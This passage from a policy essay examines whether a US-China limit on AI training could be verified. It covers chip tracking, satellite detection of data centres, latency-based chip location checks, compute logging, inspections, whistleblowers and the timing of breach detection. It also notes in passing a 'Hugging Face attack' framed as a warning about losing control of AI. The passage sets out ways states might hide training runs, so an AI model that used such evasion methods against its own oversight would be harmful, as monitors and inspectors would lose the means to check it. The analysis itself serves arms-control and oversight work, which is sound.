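McGuire also thinks Chinese leaders have no memory of a crisis like the one that made the nuclear superpowers cautious. In his account, American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 brought their countries close to war. The following year, the two countries agreed on a hotline and signed the partial test ban.

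Fear may explain less of the superpowers' cooperation than McGuire suggests. Washington and Moscow signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, three years before the Cuban missile crisis. It banned military bases and nuclear explosions from the continent and let each side inspect the other's stations, which was easy to concede because neither had weapons there. The crisis didn't solve the problem of verification. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests largely because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. The Soviet Union responded to its humiliation over Cuba by building far more missiles, and the first treaty to limit them came in 1972, when it had roughly caught up.

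China had its own nuclear scare in 1969, when its troops fought Soviet forces on their shared border and Moscow hinted that it might attack Chinese nuclear sites. Chinese leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing. They opened talks with Moscow and then improved relations with Washington, but kept building nuclear weapons and stayed out of most arms control for another two decades. A frightened country that is behind may decide that it needs to be stronger, as some Chinese officials apparently did after Mythos.

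An AI crisis might work differently if the danger came from the technology rather than a rival. Helen Toner, who co-wrote CSET's report on costly signals, considers the Hugging Face attack the most vivid warning yet of how people might lose control of advanced AI. The Center for American Progress, which quotes her, wants American officials to brief China on the attack and answer questions. It also suspects that the Communist Party believes it can control Chinese laboratories and worries more about a reckless American one. If so, another American accident could make Beijing keener on limits, provided Chinese inspectors could confirm that American companies were obeying them.

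### What a check on training would have to find

A country could break a limit on AI training by misusing a data centre that inspectors know about or by building a secret one. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think the second problem is harder. GPUs are the chips that do most AI training, and the Nvidia H100 is a common unit for comparing them.

A rough calculation shows how many a cheat would need to hide. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If 10,000 of them run at 40% of full speed, as in the earlier estimate for rented chips, a model at China's proposed export threshold takes

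10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 25 million seconds, or about 290 days.

A stricter limit on AI training is easier to break in secret because breaking it takes fewer chips. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, which 1,000 chips could reach in a month. Reaching a looser limit can take 29 days with 100,000 chips.

Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to an approved data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies can make the parts. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of those chips, and three companies make the fast memory they need. But China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would also have to enter Chinese factories.

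Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. Some of those may be smuggled chips in China, and Beijing would have to declare them without knowing whether Washington would punish the buyers, so an amnesty would probably be necessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still recommends tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres, because such data centres are so hard to find.

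**Watching data centres from outside.** Satellites can reliably spot an ordinary data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A site that size usually has large cooling towers or chiller plants that look out of place on a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a whole 100-chip facility fits in a twelve-metre container. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones.

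These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say a determined state might conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger number would be difficult. Electricity records could help, but a steady load of 10 megawatts might also belong to a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a model or answering customers' questions.

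Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that can help verify where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with an identity that is hard to fake. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Researchers have demonstrated this with H100s.

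Congress may soon require something similar. An amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would give the government a year from enactment to require exported chips to carry a mechanism that reveals illegal diversion. The semiconductor industry's trade association called such tracking "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia privately told a congressman that it could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The congressman had nothing in writing. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders cleared the bill in early December for inclusion in the annual defence package, though it had not yet become law.

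Knowing only where chips are wouldn't reveal a forbidden training run in an approved building. To detect one, inspectors would need trustworthy logs of what the chips compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) finds that such logging could eventually provide the most detailed evidence, but that it still poses unsolved technical problems. Beijing is also suspicious of American chips that report anything. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. For both governments to trust a reporting system, engineers from both countries would need to be able to examine its design.

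MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would put large clusters of chips under continuous on-site monitoring. Inspectors would measure power, heat and network traffic. If they couldn't rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The draft cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already uses round-the-clock surveillance at nuclear sites.

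Inspectors could also attach devices to the cables between chips, or rerun part of a declared training job to see whether it gives the same result. Some of these devices could work with existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around these methods, as well as the on-chip ones, until researchers make substantial progress. Shutting the chips down is much easier to verify, so inspectors could check a complete halt at a known site sooner than a limit that allowed some training.

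People who work on a secret project can reveal what satellites miss, either as whistleblowers or in interviews. Scher suggests offering informants and their families asylum, as well as rewards modelled on an American programme that gives informants 10% to 30% of the fines in financial cases and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as ready to use, but can't say how well they would work against a small, loyal team. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project to foreigners could face prosecution for espionage. As AI does more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report a secret project.

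Informants may be the only way to enforce a ban on research into more efficient training. Scher cites a finding that developers could have used fewer than eight H100 chips to produce about half of the new methods behind two leading models. No known detection technique could find every cluster that small.

| Method | How ready it is | What Beijing would have to allow | What Washington would have to allow |
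|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | New chips soon; existing ones need declarations | Inspectors in Chinese chip factories, and a list of smuggled chips | Disclosure of American companies' chips, and perhaps an amnesty for smuggling |
| Satellites and power records | Satellites now; records with cooperation | Access to electricity data | The same access to American data |
| Reports from chips | Location soon; activity needs research | Reporting devices in its data centres | Chinese examination of American chip designs |
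| Inspections | Halts soon; partial limits need research | Foreigners inside companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba | Foreigners inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Now, with uncertain results | Immunity for people who report secret projects | The same immunity, including for classified work |

Checking an AI limit also depends on what each government would permit. American law already lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection on national security grounds, and The Daily Jagran reported that Trump opposes global regulation of AI. According to The Straits Times, the plans for the SI Dialogue that Bessent described in November didn't include inspections. McGuire's statement that an agreement would be "impossible to verify" is too strong as a claim about technology, but it may be close to the truth about what either government would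 permit in 2026.

### Regulators who answer to the party

Some proposals for an AI treaty rely on national regulators that are independent of politics and can shut down a company. China is unlikely to create such a regulator. Its regulators answer to the party, and local officials often protect companies that bring growth and prestige to their region. In the early years of China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Scientists later traced emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 to the same two provinces. Officials could similarly protect an AI laboratory that was a source of local pride, and the state already owns part of DeepSeek.

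Independence would help most against a company that deceives Beijing, but central authority can also deal with such a company if the leadership cares enough. In 2020 regulators stopped the stock market launch of the financial company Ant Group days before it was due, after its founder had criticised them. Ant was one of the country's most valuable companies, and the party has the power to stop a training run too.

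If Beijing chose to cheat, no Chinese regulator would expose it, and even an independent one would probably be kept away from the project. The same could happen with a classified American project. The Center for American Progress describes the current US system for approving frontier models as "secret", so China can't rely on it either. Both countries would need inspectors who didn't work for the government they were checking. The IAEA already inspects some Chinese civilian nuclear sites alongside Chinese agencies that answer to the Communist Party, so the lack of an independent regulator needn't prevent an agreement.

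### Whether a breach would come to light in time

China might sign an agreement because it expected the checks to be weak, so its signature would be poor evidence that it meant to comply. Accepting intrusive inspections would be much better evidence. But checks that could reveal a breach also make an agreement harder to sign, since inspectors who can see everything in a laboratory can also steal from it.

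Even good checks must detect a breach quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. At first, about 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader's work. That help fades as the follower catches up, so it would need twelve months of secret development to reach the leader's frozen level. If the leader discovers the breach early in that period, it has time to restart its own programme.

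The time a follower would need to catch up by cheating shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips for ordinary uses. After two years of compliance, it would need only 5.7 months. The shorter this warning period, the more monitoring is needed to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the period falls below 6.9 months, which happens nearly 19 months into the pause.

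Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to almost 32 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. A follower with as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so the agreement would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring. By this reasoning, a China with more chips would be harder to hold to a pause, so Washington has a reason not to trade away its chip controls for little in return.

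Gan's numbers are illustrative, and two assumptions favor the agreement. The cost of monitoring excludes the security risk of admitting a rival's inspectors. The main example also gives China a fixed twelve months to respond if the United States cheats. If growing American compute shortened that period as well, the agreement would stop working sooner.

Past breaches have often taken far longer to become public. The United States made its accusation about the 2020 nuclear test more than five years later, and scientists reported the rise in CFC-11 after about five years. Governments may have secretly known earlier. Inspectors inside a declared data centre could notice a forbidden run within days, but a run at a hidden site would be harder to catch. On the figures above, a secret site with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in a month, well before a seven-month warning period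 ended, though its size would make it hard to conceal. A site with 10,000 would be easier to hide but would need more than nine months, or under five months if better methods halved the computing power required.
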